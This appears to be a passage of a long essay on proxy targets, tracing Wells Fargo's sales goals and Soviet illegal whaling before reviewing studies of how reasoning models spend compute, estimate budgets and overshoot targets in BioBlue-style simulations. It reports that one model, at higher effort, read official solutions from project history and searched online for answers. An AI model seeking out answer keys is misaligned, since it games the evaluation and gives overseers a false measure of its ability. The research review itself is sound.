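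Such a firm satisfices in several ways, yet some organizations have pursued one number for years after it stopped doing them any good. Cyert and March's theory partly explains this. In it, the level that counts as enough depends on the firm's past results and on how comparable firms are doing. An organization that raises its target each time it meets it can therefore keep expanding without ever trying to do as well as possible. A target that rises by 10% a year is 2.6 times as high after ten years.

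### Wells Fargo's sales goals

The American bank Wells Fargo wanted its customers to use it for more of their finances. Its retail division pursued this by setting goals for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. The proxy was the number of accounts, cards and other products that employees sold. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), from an inquiry by the bank's independent directors, describes how the division's leaders kept raising the goals until 2013 and passed them down to regions, branches and individual bankers. Managers called the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

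In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 bonus for the quarter. Eleven a day brought $500 and thirteen brought $800, so the last two daily sales added more to the bonus than the two before them, whereas satiation would make each extra sale worth less. Fear still seems to have mattered more than the bonuses. Managers ranked employees against each other, and some called their branches several times a day to ask about sales. Employees who admitted to misconduct mostly blamed this pressure and seldom mentioned the money.

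They met their goals partly by opening accounts that customers did not need or had not asked for. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts and the manager's husband had 21. Some bankers moved a customer's money from an old account into a new one to make the new one look used. The US consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB (2016), reported that the bank's own analysis had found more than two million accounts that customers may not have authorized.

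The bank's executives tolerated low-quality accounts, which cost it money, because they feared that stricter checks would also reduce good sales. According to many witnesses, the division's head of planning thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to gain one good one. Yet the bad accounts barely raised even the number of products per household, a figure the bank was proud of, which stood at 6.16 in late 2013. Excluding every empty or possibly unauthorized account would have lowered it by at most 0.04 in any quarter.

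Each year's junk accounts also raised the next year's goal. Suppose a branch opens 1,000 accounts, 900 useful and 100 junk, and its goal then rises by 10% a year while demand stays the same. It needs 200 junk accounts the next year and 310 the year after. Similarly, the share of the bank's new accounts that received more than a trivial deposit fell from about 90% in 2005 to less than 80% in 2012. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013.

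The bank had set up a task force on the problem in 2002, and by 2004 its investigators had linked the misconduct to sales incentives. It responded mainly by training staff and firing offenders, about 1% of the division's workforce each year. After newspaper stories in 2013, it eased the goals slightly. It announced the end of product sales goals on September 13, 2016, five days after a settlement that cost it $185 million in penalties.

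The directors who ran the Wells Fargo inquiry had a stake in its result. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), the inquiry was only nominally independent, and ISS, a firm that advises shareholders, had recommended votes against all four directors who led it. This is a good reason to be wary of the report's conclusions about the board, but less reason to doubt the account data, because they embarrass the bank.

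### Soviet whaling

The Soviet whaling industry, which unlike Wells Fargo did not have to make a profit, went much further. In 1946 the Soviet Union signed an international agreement to regulate whaling, and two years later it began to violate the agreement in secret. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham use interviews and formerly secret reports to estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them out of the official figures. In the Antarctic, the fleets reported killing 2,710 humpbacks but actually killed 48,721.

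Soviet state planners gave each whaling fleet monthly and yearly targets. Workers who met a target earned a bonus of 25% of their salary, and those who beat it by 20% earned a bonus of 60%, according to *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011). Captains who fell short risked demotion, and crew members risked losing one of the best-paid jobs in the country. Planners often based the next target on the latest catch. The *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet had a target of 128,500 tons for the 1961–62 season and produced 141,939. Its next target was 138,150 tons, and it produced 153,985.

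These tons were the estimated weight of the whales caught, not of the oil and meat that came from them. The ministry that ran whaling also ran fishing and used the same measure for both. This worked for fish, because nearly all of a fish ends up as product, but most of a whale does not. A rotten whale also counted as much as a fresh one. On busy days, crews stripped off the blubber and threw the rest overboard. Sometimes they measured a carcass and threw all of it away, and its weight still counted toward the target.

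In two seasons, two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks south of Australia and New Zealand. Shore whaling stations in both countries closed for lack of whales. Biologists on the ships warned that whole populations were disappearing, but planners ignored them. The largest illegal catches ended in 1972, when foreign observers came aboard, although some fleets falsified their figures for several more years. The last fleet stopped in 1987. By then, commercial whaling was banned internationally and the ships were expensive to maintain.

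Historians disagree about whether Soviet whaling ever made money. An earlier study calculated that producing whale oil cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much as buying it, but it relied on the false catch figures and on prices from elsewhere in Europe. The magazine Inverse also describes a profit as doubtful. Ivashchenko and Clapham found internal reports that recorded profits until the end of the 1960s, but the state set the prices. A fleet that lost money could still keep operating as long as it met its plan.

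### Paying for one task out of two

A target can draw people away from the work it is meant to encourage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use this idea to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers would respond strongly to bonuses. They argue that most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one takes effort away from the others.

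In the simplest version, a worker puts effort $t_1$ into a task that the employer can measure and $t_2$ into one that it cannot. The employer pays $\alpha$ for each unit of measured effort. The worker dislikes effort by an amount $C$ that depends only on the total, and so maximizes

$$\alpha t_1 - C(t_1+t_2)$$

Another unit of effort is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, so the worker will divide effort between the tasks only if both pay the same. The second task pays nothing. Any bonus above zero, however small, therefore moves all the effort to the first. If the employer needs both tasks, it does best to pay no bonus and simply ask for a sensible mixture. (Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, because up to a point they prefer it to idleness.)

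Real employees often care about the unmeasured task too, which makes the shift more gradual. Suppose a banker works eight hours a day, spending $x$ hours selling and $y$ helping customers. The banker earns a commission of $p$ dollars for each hour of selling and gets satisfaction worth $12\ln(y)$ dollars from helping. The banker's best choice is $y=12/p$, up to the full eight hours. The bank needs both kinds of work and gains $20\sqrt{xy}$ dollars a day before it pays the commission.

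| Commission per hour of selling | Hours selling | Hours helping | Bank's daily gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 0 | 8 | $0 |
| $3 | 4 | 4 | $80 |
| $6 | 6 | 2 | $69 |
| $12 | 7 | 1 | $53 |
| $24 | 7.5 | 0.5 | $39 |

The commission helps the bank up to $3 an hour. Beyond that, each increase still raises sales but lowers what the bank gains from them, much as in a later theorem about AI systems that optimize a proxy under a shared resource limit. An executive who watches only sales would see nothing wrong. The banker enjoys helping customers as much in the last row as in the first, but by the last row gives up more money for each hour spent helping them.

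Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes how people divide their effort among real tasks. The bankers and whalers could also produce the number without the thing it was supposed to measure. Opening an account and moving $100 into it took less work than finding a customer who wanted one. When such a shortcut exists, a bigger reward or a harsher punishment leads people to use it more.

An employer can also try to measure the neglected task. From 2010, Wells Fargo could reduce a district manager's bonus if customers left too many new accounts empty. The head of its Arizona region told a subordinate to keep the share of funded accounts above the 87.5% minimum but warned of the "opportunity costs" of getting every account funded. Managers could meet the minimum for quality and keep pushing for more sales. Other employees falsified the new measures. One branch manager and her staff entered false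 phone numbers so that the bank could not survey customers who might complain.

### Who paid the costs

Both organizations did a lot of harm, but mostly to people who had no say over the targets. BankersOnline's *Wells Fargo sales incentives lead to $185M in CMPs* describes how some customers paid overdraft fees because a banker had moved their money, or annual fees on credit cards they had never requested. Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 employees for sales violations, nearly all of them junior. Soviet catches put Australian and New Zealand whalers out of work and left fewer whales for everyone.

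The agent that values $n$ paperclips at $100\ln(n)$ stopped at 100 clips when each one cost it 1. If other people bore nine-tenths of that cost, it would continue to 1,000.

Some of the harm from whaling fell on people in the future, who could not object. Clapham and Ivashchenko's *A Whale of a Deception* describes how Yuri Mikhalev, a young biologist, lost eight months' pay after complaining to the authorities about the illegal catches. He kept writing letters until the fisheries minister, Alexander Ishkov, summoned him to Moscow. When Mikhalev said that there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, Ishkov replied, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job!"

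The penalties for breaking the rules were too small to outweigh the bonuses for meeting targets. An inspector on the *Vladivostok* fleet recorded 869 illegal kills in 1968. The ministry fined 21 people a total of 1,540 roubles, or about 73 roubles each. An average worker on one of the fleets earned about 300 roubles a month before bonuses in 1964, so meeting the target for one month was worth about 75 roubles. The inspectors had little reason to press for heavier penalties, since they received the same bonuses as the crews.

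### When the cost reached the captains

That year, breaking the rules briefly became risky for the captains of another fleet, the *Dalniy Vostok*. The fleet had found mostly undersized sperm whales, and a vice-minister sent a blunt telegram forbidding it to hunt them. The inspectors on board gave the captains and harpooners the strictest warnings they could. As many as 40% of the whales in some groups were nursing mothers. The captains tried to avoid them, and for three days the fleet caught nothing.

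Whales were still available and captains could still earn bonuses, so the warnings seem to have made the difference. But missing the target was also risky for the captains. In a month when strict penalties helped to hold the fleet to 57.9% of its target, the ministry told inspectors and captains to cooperate and meet the plan unconditionally. By the autumn, according to the inspectors, no warning or fine could slow the killing. The captains had responded within days to the threat of penalties, and then to the greater threat they faced for missing the target.

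Wells Fargo also eventually withheld or took back more than $180 million of its senior executives' pay, including $28 million from its former chief executive in the last round, according to Wells Fargo (2017). But the first of these decisions came twelve days after the bank announced the end of its sales goals, so the pay cuts cannot explain why it dropped the goals. Public exposure and the regulators' penalties are better explanations. A rule that put executives' pay at risk in 2004, when the bank already knew of the problem, might have worked much sooner.

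### Are targets themselves to blame?

Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues argued in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009) that harm of this kind is a predictable side effect of setting specific, difficult goals, because such goals narrow people's attention and tempt them to cheat or take bad risks. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had developed much of the research on goal-setting, replied that the article used anecdotes in place of evidence and misreported studies. They pointed to many experiments in which such goals improved performance, and argued that researchers already knew most of the pitfalls.

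Their complaint about anecdotes also applies to Wells Fargo and Soviet whaling. Both are famous because they went badly wrong, so they can't show how often targets do harm, but they are better evidence of how it happens. At Wells Fargo, misconduct rose as the goals became harder to meet and fell after the bank eased them, which suggests that the level of the goals mattered. But the bank also began to watch its employees more closely at about the same time, which may explain some of the fall.

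The two cases also share features that many targets lack. Past results pushed the next target up, missing it could end a career, and people could reach the number without delivering the product. A salesperson with a fixed yearly goal and a manager who checks the orders is in a different position. Even the whalers sometimes avoided reporting a high number. After 1972, some crews adjusted their records, partly to hide high catches from the ministry so that it wouldn't raise the next year's target.

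### Members with goals of their own

An organization is a poor model of a single agent in at least one respect, because its members have their own goals. The bankers who opened fake accounts were trying to keep their jobs, not to serve customers or enrich the bank. Much of the waste came from this difference between the members' goals and the organization's purpose. A paperclip maximizer would gain nothing by inflating its own count, because it wants the paperclips themselves. It could still do great harm without committing fraud if its designers had chosen paperclips as a proxy for something else.

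The members' other goals also worked against the target. At least 30% of the staff in Wells Fargo's retail division left in every twelve-month period from 2011 to 2015. Regional managers argued for lower goals, and one of them took her concerns to the bank's chief risk officer until the head of the division told her to stop. Biologists on the Soviet ships had to hand over the record of each whale for destruction within months. Dmitriy Tormosov secretly kept more than 57,000 records, which scientists later used to work out how many whales the fleets had really killed. A single agent with one open-ended goal has no members with other goals who could resist in these ways.

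## Do today's AI systems weigh the cost of more computation?

Other people pay for all of a language model's thinking, just as they bore most of the costs of the bankers' and whalers' work. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a reasoning model may write thousands of them before it answers. Each token takes electricity and chip time, which the developer or the user pays for. If developers reward only right answers in training, another thousand tokens are worth writing even if they raise the chance of success only from 90% to 90.1%. A model therefore has a reason to limit its thinking only if its training or instructions supply one. Otherwise it stops where it has learned to stop, or where software cuts it off.

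Many models now have an "effort" setting, such as low, medium or high. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways developers create it. Thinking Machines Lab gave its Inkling model an effort value during training and penalized it for each token. The developers of Kimi K3 set a token budget for each problem and penalized the model for exceeding it. With Qwen3, software interrupts the model's reasoning when its budget runs out.

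Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a page of documentation for the Claude models, describes a softer limit. The model receives a running count of the tokens it has left as it thinks, uses tools and reads the results. In the page's example, a model with 100,000 tokens checks software for security problems and finishes with about 81,000 left. The model may overrun this budget, so users who need a firm limit must also set a hard cap.

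### Long failures

People and reasoning models seem to fail at hard puzzles in different ways. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed data on people and six reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The main test used 400 visual puzzles that require working out a rule from colored grids. The models tended to reason more on puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30).

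Among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successes took about 27% longer than their failures, while the models' failed attempts ran about 26% longer than their successful ones. Some people gave up early. In the fastest quarter of human failures, the typical person had edited the grid only 16 times, compared with 79 times in the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful attempts of the same length.

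A set of intuitive reasoning questions gave a similar pattern. On a third task, about relations between things, successes took longer than failures for both people and models when Wang analyzed them separately, but each model made only five to eight errors. The data include only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the comparison is between models that solved a puzzle and models that did not. It may partly reflect differences between the models.

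These models do respond to difficulty, so the problem arises later, when they have to judge what more thinking would achieve. Wang uses a rule from resource-rational analysis, Lieder and Griffiths's theory of costly thought. An agent should take another step of reasoning if

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\mid s_t]>\kappa$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the value of answering now, given the agent's current state $s_t$, and $\kappa$ is the cost of the step. A model that persists in vain may be overestimating the left side. It may also be right to persist, because $\kappa$ is tiny.

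### Is persistence a mistake when tokens are cheap?

A model can write another thousand tokens for perhaps a fraction of a cent, whereas a person who spends another ten minutes on a puzzle gives up ten minutes of their life. If even a few of the model's long attempts succeed, persisting could be the best policy despite the long failures.

Wang proposes an experiment to test whether longer reasoning is useful. Researchers would give the same model the same problem many times, assign each run a random token budget, and ask for an answer in the same way when the reasoning ends or the budget runs out. The extra reasoning is useful if accuracy rises with the budget, but achieves little if accuracy levels off while the reasoning keeps getting longer.

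Two studies come close to this experiment. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested two older 32-billion-parameter models on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It lengthened their reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early, and capped it by forcing an answer when the model reached its budget. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cut off the reasoning of seven newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 2,198 multiple-choice questions, but kept a model's own answer if it finished before the cutoff.

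| Token budget | DeepSeek-R1-32B on AIME | Seven newer models, average |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 65.5% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 73.1% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 75.0% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 76.2% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | – |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 76.8% |
| 32,000 | – | 77.2% |
| 64,000 | – | 77.1% |

In the AIME column, each extra block of 500 tokens adds 3.2 percentage points at first, about 0.9 points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and about 0.25 between 8,000 and 12,000. After that, each block subtracts about 0.1 points. (Zhou and colleagues report a loss of 0.3 points per block, which doesn't match their own accuracy figures.)

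The evidence that more thinking does harm is weak. A fall of 0.9 points is about half a problem out of 60. Zhou and colleagues also report that, from 8,000 tokens on, the model switched from a wrong answer to a right one 43 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 61 times. That should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy was 1.1 points higher at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000. Their evidence is somewhat stronger on 198 science questions, where accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000.

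If more thinking does lower accuracy, the model is failing to estimate how much it will help, since the model treats rechecking a right answer as a reason to change it. But the experimenters made the model continue by adding "Wait", rather than letting it choose when to stop. When the newer models could stop by themselves, their accuracy leveled off without noticeably falling.

Letting the newer models finish reasoning cost $4.44 per 1,000 questions. Stopping them at 8,000 tokens would have saved roughly a quarter of that and lost about seven right answers, so each of those answers cost around 20 cents. That is well worth paying for a medical diagnosis, but not for a pub quiz answer. The case for letting models finish is therefore strong when a right answer is valuable and the tokens have no better use, but weaker when a model could use the same tokens to solve other problems.

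### Six problems, one budget

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models six problems at once and a single budget to share among them. Each set contained three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, in random order. There were 50 sets each in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. In one version the budget limited the tokens the model wrote, and in another it limited the actions the model took with software tools. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit.

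The researchers also ran each model on every problem separately at several budget levels, and used the results to work out which division of the budget would have solved the most problems. This ideal division did better than the model in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. For example, with 20% of its usual tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 solved an average of 0.60 programming problems out of six, while the ideal division would have solved 1.88. The gap was smaller with tools and an 80% budget, where the model solved 4.52 and the ideal division would have solved 5.08.

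The ideal division has an unfair advantage because it relies on results that the model could not see. An equal split needs less hindsight, and with the 80% token budget it would have beaten three or four of the six models (the paper gives both numbers). This comparison still favors the equal split, because a problem counts as solved if any separate attempt solved it within a sixth of the budget.

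Other results, which don't depend on hindsight, show that the models allocated tokens according to the order of the problems. In the version without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets, even though the order was random. With the smaller budget, the models used between 21% and 53% of the tokens on the first problem, when an equal share would have been 17%.

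This is mainly a failure to act on what the models had seen. In the version with tools, they received feedback on their work and a count of the actions they had left. In 38% to 63% of their runs, four of the six made a real change of strategy in response to new evidence, while GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did. When the budget was tight, the models often missed problems because they had used it on others. When it was looser, they more often dropped a problem partway through, even though they could solve it separately within the budget.

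Requiring a model to look at every problem before working further on any of them sometimes helped. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 but lowered Hy-3's abstract reasoning score from 1.22 to 0.48, perhaps because a quick look at an abstract reasoning problem reveals little about whether more work will help.

### Estimating what is left to spend

To divide a budget well, an agent needs some idea of how much work remains. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Instant, could estimate this. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, searches for information, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. The researchers first let each model finish a task without a budget. They then replayed the run one turn at a time and asked the same model how much more it would need to spend. The model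 could give a range or say that the task was impossible within the budget.

On all four kinds of task, all five models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They usually didn't predict failure until the last fifth of the run. Models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at these estimates. In the search task, for instance, Opus had the highest success rate, at 76%, but its estimated ranges contained the amount it actually needed only 23% of the time.

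This is a failure to estimate how much computation a task will take and how likely it is to succeed. The researchers asked for the estimates only after the runs were over, so the models had no warnings to ignore during the runs. The warnings came late, but stopping each run at the model's first estimate that success was impossible would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

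Training improves some of these estimates much more than others. Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the box-pushing puzzle. After it studied worked examples, its accuracy at judging whether it could still finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Further training by trial and error raised the share of its ranges that contained the true cost from an initial 10.5% to 47%. Trial and error alone failed completely, as the model learned to call every task impossible or to give answers in an invalid format.

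### Effort as a multiplier

A model that weighed the cost of computation would use little computation on an easy task, even at a high effort setting, because further work would soon stop being useful. Sun and colleagues tested this on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. On tasks that a model could solve at every effort level, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on a set of software tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The effort setting acted more like a multiplier on the amount of work a model did than an upper limit on it.

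Turning reasoning off did not always save money. GPT-5.6 Luna cost more than four times as much without reasoning as at low effort, because it made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4 and each call reprocessed a growing history.

The models also did not consistently beat a random choice when they picked their own effort level from a task's description. A better method was to start at the lowest level and move to the highest only if an outside check rejected the answer. This raised Kimi K3's success rate on tasks in a computer terminal from 73% to 84% and cut its costs by 30%. Part of the gain presumably comes from the second try, and many real tasks have no outside check.

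Higher effort also changed what the models did. Some of the software tasks came with a project history that contained the official solution, which GPT-5.6 Sol read in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and blocked most of the internet, the model still tried to find the answer online in 9% of tasks at low effort and 68% at extra-high effort.

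*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to mark the text that six models could have left out without losing useful work. The six included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the newest models in these studies. The amount of waste varied more between tasks and settings than between models, so choosing a newer model may affect waste less than how people set the model up.

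To check the judge, the researchers removed the marked text from Kimi K3's reasoning while the model was working. This cut 41–46% of the reasoning and largely preserved performance. The one clear exception came in a related test on tool-use tasks, where removing marked text from the first turn lowered the success rate from 75% to 66%, so some of the apparent waste was useful. The researchers could not repeat the check on Claude Fable 5.1 because Claude models' reasoning is hidden.

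### Does it help to show the budget?

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried telling a model about its limit in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* They gave qwen3-coder-30B, an open model, 136 faulty pieces of code to fix and ran it four times on each. It fixed 73.5% without a tight limit. A cap that allowed about two attempts lowered this to 53.5%, but cut the tokens used per successful repair from 13,720 to 1,179.

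Telling the model about the cap raised its success rate to 57.9%, but adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length raised it to 60.7%, so the gain doesn't seem to have come from knowing the budget. A running countdown did no better than an irrelevant message at each turn. However, the model had little to plan because it had room for only two attempts, and larger models may make better use of the information. Anthropic says that Claude uses its countdown to pace itself and finish gracefully, but gives no measurements.

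Larger models with larger budgets can make the opposite mistake and stop too soon. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to rebuild 200 programs from their documentation and a working copy. Each agent could call its model up to 1,200 times per program and always had a count of its remaining calls. With an ordinary controller, GPT-5.5 used only about 18% of its allowed calls. Its programs passed about 64% of the tests whether the limit was 400 calls or 1,200.

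Dahal and colleagues then added a controller that reviews progress, lists possible next steps, and weighs each one against the remaining budget. At the 1,200-call limit, which agents could exceed to finish work already under way, agents with this controller used between 89% and 101% of their calls, and GPT-5.5's score rose to 71.5%. With only 400 calls, however, Opus 4.8 scored lower with the new controller (56.6%) than with the ordinary one (62.7%). The new controller also handled memory differently, so weighing steps against the budget may not explain the whole gain.

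Even so, the agents that weighed their options against the budget used more computation than those that didn't, because calls below the limit carried no penalty.

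## Do today's AI systems stop when they have enough?

A model that has no incentive to save computation might still stop when more would do it no good, as a well-fed animal stops eating. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* on two small models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They placed the models in four text-only simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps each. At every step, the model saw the current state, its latest reward and its own earlier replies, and replied with how much to take.

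The simulations differed in what counted as enough. In the first, a model harvested potatoes that grew back faster if it left more of them. In the second, it ate to keep one bodily level near a target, and in the third it did the same for two independent levels. In the fourth, it split at most ten units per step between two stocks, and each extra unit in a stock earned less than the one before.

### Holding one level, then two

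The bodily levels imitated homeostasis. Each had a target of 100 and moved up or down a little at random. Food was unlimited, and a model could correct a low level by eating. It could not eat a negative amount, so it had to wait for a high level to fall.

Both models mostly kept a single level near its target. When they had to manage two levels, they often began well but then drove one far too high. The table shows part of GPT-4o-mini's most extreme run.

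| Step | Eaten for A | Eaten for B | A, distance from target | B, distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −2 | 24 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 309 |
| 32 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 327 |
| 33 | 0 | 25 | 7 | 354 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | 10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 10,978 |

At step 10, B was already above its target, but the model ate ten more units for it. By the end, B was almost 11,000 above the target. In two other runs that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, B ended 227 and 131 above its target. Claude 3.5 Haiku overshot less in its printed example, where it ate either nothing or exactly seven units for each level and B drifted to about 15 above its target.

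### Greed or counting?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures resemble the behavior of a runaway optimizer. One of their explanations is that models fall back on maximizing when they are uncertain. Another is that a model copies the pattern of its own recent replies. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and after a few dozen steps the model's input includes dozens of its own replies.

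The extreme run fits copying better. From step 31, the model ate 15 units for B, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and it was still adding five at a time when it reached 325. The numbers from 15 to 325 in fives add up to 10,710, and B rose by 10,683 over those steps, so the model was in effect counting in fives with a few interruptions. An agent that wanted B as high as possible could have asked for a billion units at step 31, because the prompt set no upper limit. A more cautious maximizer might have raised the amount gradually to see what happened, but the model's rewards were lower the further B was from its target.

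The printed steps include eight cases where A was below its target and the model's next reply is shown. Each time, the model ate roughly the right amount for A and nothing for B. At step 100, for example, A was six units short and B was nearly 11,000 too high, and the model ate six for A and none for B, which was exactly right. An agent devoted to B would have had no reason to stop eating for B and eat for A instead.

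The potato simulation is further evidence against a general tendency to maximize. Haiku took too many potatoes, which slowed their regrowth, but GPT-4o-mini took too few. In one run, GPT-4o-mini let the stock reach its limit of 20 and then harvested two, three and four potatoes in a repeating cycle, although it could have taken more without running the stock down. Copying explains both this run and the one with 11,000 units too many, while greed explains only the run with the excess.

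### Ten units to share

The fourth simulation produced behavior that looks more single-minded. In one run, Haiku split its ten units evenly between A and B at step 4, then took six of A and four of B, then seven and three, and so on until it was taking only A. It repeated that choice for the last 90 steps and finished with 1,076 units of A and 154 of B. If the reward for each stock had risen with the logarithm of its size, like the value of paperclips in the worked example, another unit of B would by then have been worth about seven times as much as another unit of A.

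Here too, the model moved one unit at a time until it reached a limit, in this case a budget of ten units a step. The budget stopped the count at ten but didn't bring the model back to an even split.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may also contribute, if developers add up a model's scores for different qualities. Under a plain sum, ten units of A are worth the same as five each of A and B, so the model isn't rewarded for balance. Nobody has shown that this happened with these two models. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that balance was beneficial improved results, but some runs still failed. Even with that sentence in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini abandoned an even split after one step and took only B from step 6 on.

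### How far to trust BioBlue

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report no overall failure rates in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*. They look at individual runs because, they argue, averages would hide the failures, which begin at different steps and can favor either stock. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the failed runs. GPT-4o-mini may have had a high failure rate with two levels. One example is labeled as coming from the ninth sheet of a file that contains only failed runs, so if each sheet holds one run, at least nine of the ten failed in some way, though some of the failures may have been mild.

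Eating also earned a small positive reward of its own, much like the bonus for sweet food in Keramati and Gutkin's model of animals, so the models had some reason to overeat. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt for a single level also mentions a reward for the action taken, and the models mostly stopped in time with that prompt.

Hiding the models' earlier replies from them would help to separate the explanations. According to Pihlakas and Kuriakose, the models didn't strictly need those replies to do these tasks. If the drift disappeared, copying would be the likely cause. If a model still ate to reach a level that was far too high, a real preference for more would be more likely.

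A third version of the paper appeared in 2026. PulseAugur's automated summary of it, *LLMs exhibit runaway optimizer failures in AI safety benchmarks*, describes the likely cause as a self-reinforcing pattern in the model's list of past actions, which is the copying explanation. There seems to be no published rerun on newer models, and GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are now far behind the best ones. BioBlue therefore shows that a model can hold a level for a while and then stop doing so, but it doesn't show how often current models fail this way.

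### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A maximizer with the wrong goal should keep going wrong in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study whether AI failures look like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like a mess. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}$$

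Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the fraction of a model's total error that comes from variance. Variance measures how widely the model's results scatter around their own average, while bias is the distance between that average and the correct result. Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time, and 1 for a model whose attempts miss in different directions but are right on average.

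The measure is easiest to follow for programming tasks, where the researchers checked a model's code with tests. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose the model passes a particular test in a fraction $p$ of its attempts. Its average result is $p$, which is $1-p$ away from a perfect score, so

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

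Dividing the variance by the error leaves $p$. For a single test, error-incoherence is simply the pass rate.

| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

The model in the last row is the most reliable of the four and has the most "incoherent" errors. Its bias and variance are both smaller than those of the model above it, but the drop in bias is proportionally larger. Over many tests, error-incoherence equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model tried again. When it is high, a second attempt could fix most of the remaining mistakes.

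### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software, and answered questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. For the multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far the models departed from the right answer, and two other formulas gave similar results.

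In all of these settings, the models' errors were less consistent on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it replied differently almost every time. It would be hard to infer a fixed desire for survival from those replies.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained the pattern. They split attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly less consistent. Since accuracy barely changed, the arithmetic in the table can't account for the difference in consistency.

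*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that longer reasoning could lead to more scattered answers whoever does the reasoning. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can support several. If so, the correlation between reasoning length and scatter still holds, but it would be weaker evidence that long thought makes a model lose track of what it is doing.

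Unlike letting a model reason longer on its own, raising its reasoning setting slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more chances to correct themselves. Averaging several attempts worked better, since the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of attempts. Averaging is practical for exam questions but not for irreversible actions.

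### The dispute over larger models

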